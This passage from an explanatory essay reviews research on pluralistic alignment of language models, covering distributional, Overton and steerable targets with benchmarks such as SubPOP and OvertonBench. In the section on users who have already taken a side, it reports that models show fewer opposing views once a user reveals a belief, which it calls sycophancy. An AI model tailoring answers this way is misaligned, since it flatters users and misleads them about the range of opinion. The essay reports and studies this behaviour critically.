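The gains were similar across groups. For Llama-2-7B, training removed between 38% and 54% of the avoidable error in each of the 22 groups, and an average of 43% in groups that were not in the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29. To check that the model was using the group labels, Suh and colleagues gave it the wrong ones. Its predictions for people with one level of education got worse as the label moved further from that level, much as the opinions of real groups differ more when their education differs more. The model did not show this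 pattern before the training.

More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training questions produced about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 25 times as much data would bring a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to 0.07, still more than twice the floor.

### The full distribution against the most popular answer

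The row for the most popular answer comes from a test that compared majority labels with full distributions, using the same model and survey data. On OpinionQA, majority labels reduced the distance by 0.010 and full distributions reduced it by 0.067. On the General Social Survey, the reductions were 0.028 and 0.085. A model given the most popular answers to thousands of questions did only slightly better on OpinionQA than giving every answer equal probability.

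The measure makes some of this gap inevitable. A model that learned its majority labels perfectly would put all its probability on one option, and the Wasserstein distance would penalise the missing spread. A model trained on majority labels could still keep some spread where it was unsure which option had won, but that uncertainty evidently did little to reproduce the real divisions of opinion. Suh and colleagues do not report which version was better at predicting the most popular answer, so the test doesn't show that majority labels fail at that task.

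Another of their comparisons suggests that a system can improve at naming the most common answer and still match the full distribution poorly. An existing system combined several models, each trained on the writing of a different community. It named the wrong top answer on 56% of OpinionQA questions, compared with 73% for ordinary prompting, but its distance from the full distribution was 0.285, far worse than a guess that gives every answer equal probability.

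Suh and colleagues also tried training on multiple copies of each question, each paired with a single answer, with the answers in proportion to the survey results. With 100 copies per question, the distances were 0.107 and 0.123, almost the same as with soft labels. This is good evidence that training on individual answers preserves the split of opinion, as the mathematics of the loss predicts. The researchers say that soft labels do better by more than rounding can explain, but the differences are smaller than the rounding error they calculate.

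Survey training also undid much of the narrowing in a model already trained with RLHF. The chat version of Llama-2-7B started at a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA because it tended to put most of its probability on one answer letter, whatever the question. After training, it reached 0.109, close to the base model's 0.106. On the General Social Survey, it ended at 0.148, worse than the base model's 0.121.

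With other training methods, survey data can instead narrow the spread of a model's answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* used DPO to train a 70-billion-parameter model on individual respondents' answers to the World Values Survey. The model's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of its answers fell from 64% to 50% of the human spread. In a smaller model, reinforcement learning with a reward based on the distribution of answers cut the spread from 73% to 21%. SubPOP's advantage probably comes from a loss that compares whole distributions directly, though the studies also differ in their models, surveys and measures.

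### What a small model gained and lost

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, examined what else changes when a model learns proportions. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 70% of a 1,506-question version of OpinionQA, with soft labels for the whole population. Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the unseen ones, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

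Jo compared this with raising the temperature, which cannot correct a model that ranks the options wrongly. The best single temperature reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing a temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but only because he used the real answers to choose each one.

He then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Results improved for nearly every combination, and the largest gains came when the topics were related, such as training on politics and testing on trust in institutions. This suggests that a developer might not need to poll people on every issue, although assuming so would be risky for an issue unlike any in the training data.

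A second experiment used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants try to guess the most common answers that 100 people gave to a question. For example, when asked to name something people read besides books, 49 people said magazines and 43 said newspapers. The questions have no lettered options, so the model has to come up with the answers as well as their frequencies. After training, the average total variation distance on unseen questions fell by 0.07 to 0.67. That is still a poor match, and for about 20% of these questions the model produced none of the answers people had given.

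The *Family Feud* model also got worse at creative writing. It broke off about one in three short stories early, and when asked for a joke it usually gave the setup without the punchline. The model probably learned to stop early because its training answers were only a few words long and ended with a stop marker, so the distributional target may not be responsible. Training a comparison model on only the most popular answer to each question would have tested this, but Jo did not do so. The model trained on OpinionQA answered open-ended requests much as before.

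On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, that model became less accurate and less certain in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo displays. He suspects that training it to spread probability over answer letters made it less certain of the letters on other tasks. The *Family Feud* model became more accurate on the same test. Side effects that differ this much between two datasets are hard to predict, and Jo's results come from a single small model.

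### How a good score can mislead

As with the city's two districts, a model can match a whole population while getting every group in it wrong. The population's distribution is a weighted average of its groups' distributions:

P_H(y | x) = Σ w_g P_H(y | x, g),

where w_g is the fraction of people who belong to group g. In Wu and Bodhwani's version, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two figures has an overall total variation distance of 0, but a distance of 0.6 within each group. The overall distance can never be larger than the weighted average of the group distances, so it may hide errors about groups but will not exaggerate them.

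Reporting each group separately solves this problem, but the data for small groups are noisy. In Suh and colleagues' study, the trained Llama-3-70B model had a distance of 0.078 for Southerners and 0.157 for Hindus. Some of that gap may reflect unequal treatment, but Hindus also had a higher sampling floor (0.079, compared with 0.017 for Southerners) because they made up less than 1% of respondents in a typical survey. Any estimate for a small group should therefore come with the number of respondents and a margin of error.

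A model can also have a low overall distance while leaving out a minority's answer. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a question on which people choose three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0 has a total variation distance of only 0.1, yet it never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. A model that predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same distance but gives all three answers.

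The KL divergence used in SubPOP is about 0.03 for the model that keeps all three answers and infinite for the one that drops an answer, because the formula divides by the model's probability, which is zero for the dropped answer. This makes it a good training loss for preserving the answers of small minorities. But Suh and colleagues report their test results in Wasserstein distances, which would not reveal whether the model kept those answers.

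The score also depends on how researchers extract the distribution. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) measured the same models in several ways. GPT-4's average total variation distance was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 sample answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read its token probabilities. A uniform guess across the answer options had a distance of 0.363, so GPT-4 was more accurate than that guess by the first two methods and less accurate by the third.

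A simpler test shows that lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the gap. Meister and colleagues asked models to simulate a biased coin, with the probability of heads given in the prompt. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were still badly off, but the percentages they stated and the sequences of flips they wrote were much closer to the given probability.

The formal target concerns the probability that a model gives each answer, so a model can score well on stated percentages without meeting it. Liu and colleagues had three models represent particular countries and compared the answer with the highest stated percentage to the answer with the highest token probability. The two differed on 37% of World Values Survey questions. A developer could report that a model correctly states which option most Brazilians favour, even though the model picks a different one when answering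 as a Brazilian.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of a model's token probabilities and its stated percentages. Across six models and three datasets, this average agreed with the token probabilities about the top answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. But the distance from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The method describes a model more faithfully without changing how it answers.

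### Answering by random draw

If a model meets the target and a program samples its answers, it can agree with people less often than a model that always gives the majority answer. The arithmetic is the same as for the simulated groups. On the car vote, the sampled answers would agree with a randomly chosen resident 50.5% of the time, against 55% for a model that always said "yes". With two options and a majority share s, the gap is (2s − 1)(1 − s), which is 4.5 percentage points at 55–45 and reaches its maximum of 12.5 points when 75% of people are on one side. More options can widen it further. In the survey on income inequality, with shares of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%, a random draw would agree with a random respondent only 37.5% of the time.

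Scoring a model by how often it matches individual respondents can strongly reward it for ignoring minorities. On the real survey data in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, always giving each country's most common answer to a question would have matched respondents 63.2% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the study's most accurate model. This simple rule had an advantage because it was based on the real answers, but it predicted no disagreement within any country.

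Average agreement also doesn't show who is disappointed. If the model always answers "yes", the 45% who disagree never get an answer they agree with, while a random draw sometimes gives each side its answer. This is part of the usual case for deciding by lottery. The argument applies when something is at stake in each answer, but it is much weaker when someone only asks a chatbot for its view, because hearing one's own opinion 45% of the time is not obviously a benefit.

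Inconsistency is a more practical objection. A resident who asked the car question on two successive days would get opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%. A resident who asked it every day for five days would have a 93% chance of hearing both answers. Since nothing about the city or the arguments would have changed, the resident would have good reason to stop trusting the model.

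Random draws can also produce contradictions across questions, because the target sets the proportions for each question separately. In the earlier example, three citizens voted separately on a tram line, a library and the tax rise the city would need to afford both. The tram and the library each got two thirds of the votes, and the tax got one third. A model that drew its three answers independently would support both projects and reject the tax about 30% of the time, although no citizen holds that combination of views. Drawing one citizen and answering as that person throughout would avoid the contradiction, but each user would then get only one point of view.

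Finally, a model that matches a population will repeat that population's mistakes. If 30% of people believed that antibiotics cure colds, the model would say so in 30% of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues similarly point out that the more common a harmful opinion is, the more often a proportional model will give it. The benchmark SimBench includes factual questions that people often get wrong, and a model that answered them all correctly would score lower for not reproducing the errors. Jo's OpinionQA model scored lower on general knowledge, which suggests that training on divided opinion can make a model less reliable on settled facts even when the training data contains no falsehoods.

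### Replies to the objections

The simplest reply is to state the shares instead of sampling from them. A chatbot that says about 55% of residents want to close the centre can give the same answer every day. It also avoids asserting popular falsehoods, because "about 30% of people believe that antibiotics cure colds" can be true even though the belief is false. Meister and colleagues found that models did best when they stated percentages, which supports this approach. The researchers suggest that a program could draw samples from those percentages if a simulation needs individual answers.

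However, a reply that states shares of opinion tells the resident what other people think, when the question was whether the city should close its centre. The reply may also sound more precise than it is. On a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's average error of 0.229 would put its estimate of a 55% share anywhere from 32% to 78%. Newer or specially trained models may do better, but a stated share still needs a margin of error and, if it is based on a poll, the poll's date.

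A developer could instead use the target only for contested questions of value and train the model to give the correct answer to questions of fact. This would fix the antibiotics example but not the inconsistency, because the model's sampled answers would still vary on questions of value. Many questions also mix value and fact. Whether to close the centre, for example, depends partly on how much residents value quiet streets and partly on whether traffic would move elsewhere, and survey answers do not separate these reasons.

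Sorensen and colleagues suggest a filter that removes unreasonable answers before the model matches the rest. If three answers had shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the last was unreasonable, the target would become about 56% and 44%. Their definition counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", so a falsehood that 30% of people believe could pass on popularity alone. They allow for further restrictions, such as safety rules, and a developer would need one based on evidence to exclude such falsehoods. The filtered shares would no longer describe the population, so Wu and Bodhwani would have the developer report that it had changed the distribution on purpose.

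The third option is to use distributional models only to forecast opinion, which largely removes the objections. A forecaster should predict people's mistakes, and nobody expects simulated survey respondents to agree with one another. Using a separate model for forecasting would also protect the chatbot from side effects like those Jo found. Suh and colleagues, for example, describe their models as a way to test draft questions and identify groups that a survey should sample more heavily, and say the models should not replace human respondents.

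Accuracy is then the main limitation. On a yes-or-no question, an average error of 0.094, the best SubPOP result on OpinionQA, could mean predicting 46–54 when the real vote is 55–45. A poll of 18 randomly chosen residents would have about the same average error. For a single important vote, the city would do better to ask a few hundred people. The model is more useful for screening hundreds of draft questions across many groups, when polling even 18 people about each would be slow and expensive.

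## Overton targets: presenting the range of reasonable views

An Overton target requires each response to present the whole range of reasonable views. A distributional model instead gives each user one sampled view.

Sorensen and colleagues define the target formally. They write W(x) for the Overton window of a question x, meaning the set of all reasonable answers to it. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if, for every question,

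M(x) = W(x).

A response can miss this target by leaving out a reasonable answer or by including an unreasonable one. W(x) is a set, so each answer is either in it or not. If 45% of people hold one view and 5% hold another, both views may be in W(x), and the response need not mention either figure.

Suppose the city asks its 100 citizens to explain their votes on closing the centre. Of the 55 who voted yes, 50 want a full closure and 5 want exemptions for disabled drivers. The other 45 want the centre to stay open.

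| Kind of answer | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Majority | "Yes, the city should close its centre to private cars." |
| Overton | "People disagree about this. Some want a full closure, for quieter and safer streets. Some want the centre to stay open, because they depend on driving there. Others would close it but exempt disabled drivers, who may have no other way in." |
| Overton with shares | "In a poll of 100 citizens, 50 wanted a full closure, for quieter and safer streets. Another 45 wanted the centre to stay open, because they depend on driving there. The other 5 would close it but exempt disabled drivers, who may have no other way in." |

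The last answer includes the shares but does not follow a distributional target, because the model would give the same response every time. Both Overton answers also include the exemption, which the yes-or-no ballot did not show.

Ordinary training may already move models some way towards this target. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* re-examined the loss of variety after alignment in open-ended question answering. It attributes most of the loss to two changes: aligned models drop irrelevant material, and they write longer responses that combine what the original model would have spread over several. On this account, some of the variety that seems lost has moved from across responses into single responses. But the paper compares these responses with the original model's answers, so it does not establish that they cover what people think.

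### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani use two measures to test that. Let O_H be the set of views that people hold or regard as defensible, and O_M the set of views in the model's response. Then

Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

where the bars mean "the number of views in". Coverage is the fraction of people's views that the response includes, and validity is the fraction of the response's views that people support.

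Suppose a larger survey finds five distinct views on the car question, and two models respond to it.

| Response | Views presented | Of these, views people hold | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Long | 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The long response includes seven views that the short one leaves out, but people hold only one of them. It still scores higher on coverage, because coverage counts that one view and does not penalize the other six.

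Invented views can also raise coverage directly, because a judge has to decide whether two differently worded views are the same. Suppose the long response left out closing the centre at weekends but included an invented proposal to close it on alternate days. A lenient judge might count these as a match, raising coverage to 1.0. Wu and Bodhwani also want researchers to remove paraphrases, so that one position isn't counted as several.

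Both measures depend on how finely the researcher divides opinion. A response that includes two of four views has a coverage of 0.5. If the researcher splits one of the missing views into three, the same response covers two of six, or 0.33.

Good coverage also doesn't imply the right frequencies. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) measures coverage and frequencies separately on sets of book reviews by people and by models. If a model wrote 97 of 100 reviews from one perspective and one from each of three others, it would cover all four, but its frequencies would be wrong if human reviewers were evenly divided among them.

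### Asking people whether a response represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people directly whether they felt represented. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on other subjects such as work, religion and family. The 1,208 participants were representative of the US public by age, gender, ethnicity and political party.

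For each of three questions, participants wrote a short statement of their own view and rated eight models' responses from 1 to 5 for how well the response represented that view. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4, meaning "mostly represented".

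A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The study found six viewpoints on gun control. A response that covered only two of them, the most popular (61% of participants) and one held by about 5%, would score 0.33 unweighted and about 0.66 weighted.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
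| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering any one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | |
| Covering only the largest viewpoint | | 0.52 |
| Pooling everything the eight models covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The eight models' unweighted scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. It was also the only model to beat the weighted baseline, which is the score for a response that satisfies only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy because their members' ratings vary more.

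The baseline of 0.17 implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints. With about 60 participants per question and about half of them in the largest group, the other groups averaged about six people each. One or two ratings could therefore determine whether a response was counted as covering a small group's view.

The cutoff is also stricter than the study's formal definition, which counts a viewpoint as covered if most of its holders feel represented. If three people in a group rate a response 5 and two rate it 1, most feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4 and the response fails. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that the models' ranking is stable under other cutoffs. This stability supports the comparison between models more than it supports 0.39 as an absolute measure.

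OvertonBench does not measure validity, so an invented view lowers a model's score only if it makes participants feel less well represented. The eight models it tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current models.

Because human studies are slow and expensive, the researchers tried to automate the ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that person's ratings of other responses to the same political question, and asked it to predict the missing rating. Its average error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other ratings.

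The paper reports an average rank correlation of 0.88 between models' human and predicted scores. But each comparison replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept the human scores of the other seven. If we instead rank all eight models by the paper's predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh by human ratings and first by Gemini's predictions. The human scores on these questions all lie between 0.22 and 0.36, so small errors can easily reorder the models. A developer could not safely use the automated score to choose between similar models.

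Researchers have nevertheless begun to rely on automated judges. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to present a wider range of views and tests them with OvertonBench's automated ratings. It changes the judge's prompt to suit these broader responses and calls this an adjusted setting, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original OvertonBench scores.

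### Users who have already taken a side

A model's coverage can also depend on what the user reveals. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WildSCOPE, a collection of about 1,200 Reddit threads on subjective questions. Its scoring method, PluralEval, breaks the comments into single opinions, groups those that match, and checks which groups of opinions a model's response expresses.

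They found that coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's own belief. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A resident who mentions that she opposes the closure would see fewer of the other views than a resident who asks neutrally. This is a failure unless she asked for help arguing her own side.

One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that PluralEval mostly ignores how common each view is. Mundada and colleagues replied that they follow the usual convention for Overton pluralism, whose target is a set of views without frequencies. The same reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and ideologically skewed, and the researchers agreed to present their results as specific to the platform. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), another benchmark that uses Reddit comments, warns that its data can include loosely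 related material.

The area chair overseeing the reviews asked for evidence that people see higher-scoring responses as more pluralistic. The researchers reported that they had asked people to check how opinions were matched to responses. This test is narrower because a method could match opinions correctly and still reward responses that readers find lopsided.

### Minority opinions in summaries of public deliberation

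A model answering an open question may omit a view because it hasn't learned that anyone holds it. This isn't a reason for omissions when it summarises a public deliberation, because the opinions are in the prompt. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary on several qualities, including how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained an automated judge on these ratings and used it to compare 18 models.

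To study minority opinions, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI changes people's lives. They defined a minority opinion in two ways. The first relied on asking people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. The second used software to find the opinions whose content was most unusual among those with the same stance or topic.

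| How the study defined a minority | Gap in representation on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own report | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Unusual content | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The gap is how much lower the minority opinions scored on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002, so the unequal sizes of the groups do not explain the result. The judge's scale extends beyond both ends of the five-point rating scale, and 0.08 on it corresponds to about 0.6 of a rating point. The other gaps correspond to between 0.2 and 0.3 of a point.

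These disadvantages are small but fairly consistent, and the judge may cause some of them. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. Many people who placed themselves in the minority expressed uncertainty, and hesitant opinions may be harder for the judge to match with any summary. The random groups do not rule this out. Asking the same people to rate the summaries themselves would test it.

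The two definitions also identified largely different sets of people, with less than 10% overlap. One unusual opinion came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave that out. A low score for an unusual remark is weaker evidence of unfairness than a low score for a position that many people hold. The software searched for unusual content within each stance, so it would not flag the less popular stance on tariffs.

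### Who decides what is reasonable

All these studies start from views that people happened to express, but the Overton target is the set of reasonable views, so someone has to decide which ones qualify. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people and grouping their answers, then narrowing the list with a second poll on reasonableness, a minimum level of support, or a rule imposed from above. They also consider using expert annotators, but expect this to be hard to scale.

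Requiring a minimum level of support for each view makes the result sensitive to chance, even though the rule looks neutral. Suppose the city includes any view that at least 5 of 100 citizens on a panel express. If exactly 5% of residents want the exemption for disabled drivers, about 44% of randomly chosen panels will leave it out. As with a majority label, a small difference in the count can decide whether a view is included at all.

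The reference population matters as much as the threshold. If disabled residents make up 5% of the city and 40% of them want the exemption, those supporters are only 2% of all residents. Unless enough other residents also support the exemption, a city-wide threshold of 5% would exclude a view that is common among the people the exemption most affects.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would separate these cases. Researchers would ask several well-sampled groups the same question, collect each group's views, and record which views each group considers relevant or defensible, along with any disagreement about what is reasonable. A model could then indicate whether a view has broad support or is supported mainly within one group.

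That would make the decision easier to inspect, but somebody must still choose the groups and set the threshold. OvertonBench avoids the problem by counting every viewpoint found in its voting data, so strictly speaking it measures coverage of the views people hold. All its participants were in the United States, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the range of acceptable views differs between societies and changes over time.

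### Popular errors, rare arguments and exclusionary views

As the antibiotics example showed, a false claim can count as reasonable just because it is popular. Sorensen and colleagues apply the Overton target to questions without a single established correct answer. A developer can use this condition to screen out questions that evidence has settled, such as whether antibiotics cure colds.

Their definition counts an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. A false belief that nearly everyone shared would pass the second test. Developers should give evidence priority when the two tests conflict.

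Some factual questions have more than one defensible answer, such as which country a disputed territory belongs to. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, an online database of facts. None of the models reliably acknowledged the dispute, and having them reason before answering did more harm than good. A model that gives one confident answer to every factual question would avoid popular errors but fail to acknowledge these disputes.

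A rare view with a good argument creates the opposite problem. Suppose one resident in 100, a traffic engineer, has evidence that closing the centre would send lorries past a school. This view falls within the window under the definition, because suggestive evidence is enough without popular support. But a random panel of 60 people would have about a 55% chance of including nobody who held a view with 1% support. Even if the panel included the engineer, one person would not form a group in OvertonBench. Finding such arguments requires someone to search for them and judge their quality, which makes the result depend more on experts. I think the search is worth that dependence on questions with a large factual component.

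The hardest case is a view that denies other people's standing. Suppose 10% of residents say the city should ignore what immigrants think about the closure. That may be enough support for the view to count as reasonable unless the developer adds a rule against it. One could argue for excluding it because the Overton target exists to give people's views a fair hearing, which this view would deny to immigrants. The argument against excluding it is that a developer with the power to exclude views may use that power too freely, and that users may need to know what some of their neighbours believe.

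A model can respect both concerns by reporting that some residents hold the view without presenting it as reasonable. It should also separate a policy from the worst reason for it. Someone may oppose the closure out of contempt for immigrants, but the model should still include the position that the centre should stay open. A developer who excludes a view should disclose this publicly, because the exclusion limits the model's possible score. If researchers count five views and the model deliberately omits one, its coverage cannot exceed 0.8.

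### False balance

Critics may also object that setting views side by side can make them look equally well supported, an error known as false balance or bothsidesism. In the Overton answer to the car question, the exemption gets about as much space as the full closure, although ten times as many citizens want the full closure. The error is worse on scientific questions, where a reader may conclude that experts are evenly split when almost all of them agree.

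Sorensen and colleagues accept that this can happen if the developer defines the Overton window badly. Keeping settled questions out of the target removes the worst cases. For the remaining cases, they suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

Many questions call for a response that covers both how many people hold a view and how well the evidence supports it. Suppose 45% of residents oppose a road closure because they expect traffic to move into side streets, but a six-week trial found no increase in traffic there. Reporting only the 45% would make the fear look better founded than it is, while reporting only the trial result would hide how many people remain unconvinced.

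Models may get these figures wrong. Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that language models struggled to express certainty, and the reviews of the WildSCOPE paper describe models as unable to rank opinions accurately by popularity. A developer should therefore supply a poll instead of relying on the model's own estimates. If there is no poll, the plain Overton answer is more honest than one with invented percentages.

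Reporting the share of people who hold each view can also influence the reader. Someone who learns that only 5 of 100 citizens want an exemption for disabled drivers may dismiss it without considering the argument for it. This seems to me a smaller risk than misleading people about where opinion stands, but it is a good reason to give the argument before the number.

The alternatives to an Overton answer can also mislead. A majority answer hides the disagreement, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that even an apparently neutral answer may omit or misrepresent minority views. On a question of values that divides a city 55–45, I think a confident "yes" misleads readers more than a list that gives a small group too much space.

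### Meta's aim for Llama 4

Developers have adopted parts of this target as aims. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it wanted the model to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" without favouring some views over others. Meta cited the left-leaning bias of language models as a reason.

This is narrower than an Overton target because it assumes that an issue has two sides. A typical OvertonBench question has about six viewpoints, so a response that covered two would score about 0.33. For the car closure, a model could present the cases for and against without mentioning the exemption.

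Meta's aim also combines coverage with neutrality, but a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Meta reported that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Yet Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the older Llama 3.3 scored higher on both sets of questions, with and without weighting. On the political questions, the unweighted scores were 0.29 for Llama 3.3 and 0.26 for Llama 4 Maverick. That gap is too small to show that the newer model was worse, but it gives no evidence that reducing the lean widened the range of views.

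Human judges in an earlier study tended to see more slant in the models with higher coverage on the political questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage of the seven models compared and ranked second most slanted. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, which could easily be chance with so few models. Still, a developer who tests only for political slant will not learn whether users can find their own views in the answer.

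## Steerable targets: taking up a specified perspective

A resident who opposes closing the city centre to cars may want the model to make her case well, but an Overton answer would give it only a sentence or two. Under a steerable target, she names a perspective and the model answers from it.

Sorensen and colleagues define the target relative to a set of attributes, A, which can include values, schools of thought and groups of people. A model M is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for every question x and every attribute a in A, the response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it. The developer has to choose A, and may want to leave out attributes such as hatred of a group. Sorensen and colleagues concede that this choice can be as subjective as deciding which views are reasonable.

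Only some attributes determine the answer. Someone who holds that a city must never restrict driving can only vote no on the closure, but a suburban resident could vote either way, since 30% of the suburban citizens in the earlier example voted yes. A reader can check an answer against a stated principle, but checking it against a group requires evidence of what the group's members think.

### Moving towards a group, and past it

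A model may change its answer when told to take up a perspective without coming any closer to it. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the model with the people it is supposed to represent, before and after the instruction:

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_g, P_H).

Here P_H is the distribution of answers among members of group g, P₀ is the model's distribution without any instruction, and P_g is its distribution when told to answer as a member of g. D is a distance measure, such as total variation. A positive Δ means the instruction brought the model closer to the group.

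Suppose a model answers "yes" to the car question with probability 0.55 by default, and a researcher tells it to answer as a suburban resident. The table shows six possible results.

| Probability of "yes" after the instruction | Distance from the suburbs' 0.30 | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | −0.03 |

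The model that ends at 0.10 exaggerates suburban opposition to the closure. Suburban residents are 25 percentage points less favourable than the default answer, but the model moved 45 points. In a sample of 50 suburban residents, it would predict 5 supporters when there are really 15. Its Δ is still positive, and the same as that of the model that barely moved. With two options, Δ stays positive until the model has moved twice as far as it should, so researchers should also report whether the remaining error is an undershoot or an overshoot.

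*CoMPosT* (2023) defines caricature as exaggeration of the characteristics that set a persona apart. A complete distortion doesn't count, so the model that moved to 0.70 is wrong about the suburbs without caricaturing them. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) provides a real example of caricature. It asked language models to place US political parties on a seven-point scale. The models' answers could contain some truth about where the parties stand, but they tended to be more polarised than people's.

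A probability of 0.10 on a single question could come from caricature, which exaggerates the difference between the districts, or from the tendency of simulated people to agree too much, which sharpens the majority within one of them. A question on which the districts agree would help to distinguish the two. If 70% of each district wanted more benches, a model that gave 95% for both would be sharpening the majority, while one that gave 95% for the centre and 45% for the suburbs would be showing a difference that doesn't exist. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including such questions, rewording the instruction to see whether the result holds, and checking that steering doesn't damage unrelated abilities.

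### Too much difference or too little

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured how much language models exaggerate differences between countries. They had four open models answer six questions from the World Values Survey as people from six countries, and a 50-item personality test as people from three. They simulated 300 respondents for each combination of country, model and prompting method. They then calculated how far each country's simulated answers were from the average of all the countries, and divided the result by the same figure for real people. A score of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones do.

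| Prompting method | Differences between countries, compared with real ones |
|---|---|
| Country of birth and residence only | 184–501% |
| One-line persona expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
| Detailed profile with demographics, beliefs and lifestyle | 14–59% |

The percentages make the distortion look larger than it is, because the underlying measure grows roughly with the square of the differences. When Chae and colleagues increased every country's deviation from the average by half in real answers, the score rose to between 231% and 254%. A score of 501% therefore corresponds to deviations roughly double the real size. Some of the excess may again come from sharpening, since countries also look further apart when nearly all of each country's simulated citizens give the same answer.

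The detailed profiles erred in the opposite direction, but this may be because of how the researchers built them. The program drew personality and demographic details from the same list for every country, so a simulated Kenyan and a simulated German could have much the same life. This method still came closest to real answers in six of eight comparisons, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. A low average distance from each country's answers therefore does not guarantee that the model distinguishes between the countries. As Chae and colleagues acknowledge, the score measures only the size of differences between countries, so two countries could swap positions without changing it.

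### Describing a person or giving their past answers

The simplest way to steer a model is to put a profile in the prompt. A typical template, from *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), tells the model to answer "as if you are" a member of a group, such as people with a conservative worldview. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) examined prompts from 47 papers and found that they varied mainly in how they asked the model to adopt the role and in the words they used to signal demographics. Profiles take little effort and need no retraining, but the model has to supply the opinions itself, and Wu and Bodhwani consider a group label alone weak evidence of how opinions divide within the group.

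Past judgements are better evidence because they record what people chose. They also let a model treat two groups alike where their members gave similar answers. But like a yes-or-no ballot, they only show people's choices among the options they had.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn from such records. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, many of which require a model to predict a person's next answer from their earlier ones. In a task drawn from the World Values Survey, for example, the prompt contained up to 21 of a respondent's answers. The model has to start with probabilities that allow for many kinds of people and adjust them with each answer. The researchers call this in-context steerability.

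One study compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1), using the best result from three prompt formats for each instruction-tuned version. Out of 76 comparisons, instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35, made no significant difference in 33 and improved it in 7. (These counts add up to 75, not 76.) Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot responses a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains a model to do. On general tasks with right answers, instruction tuning helped more often than it hurt.

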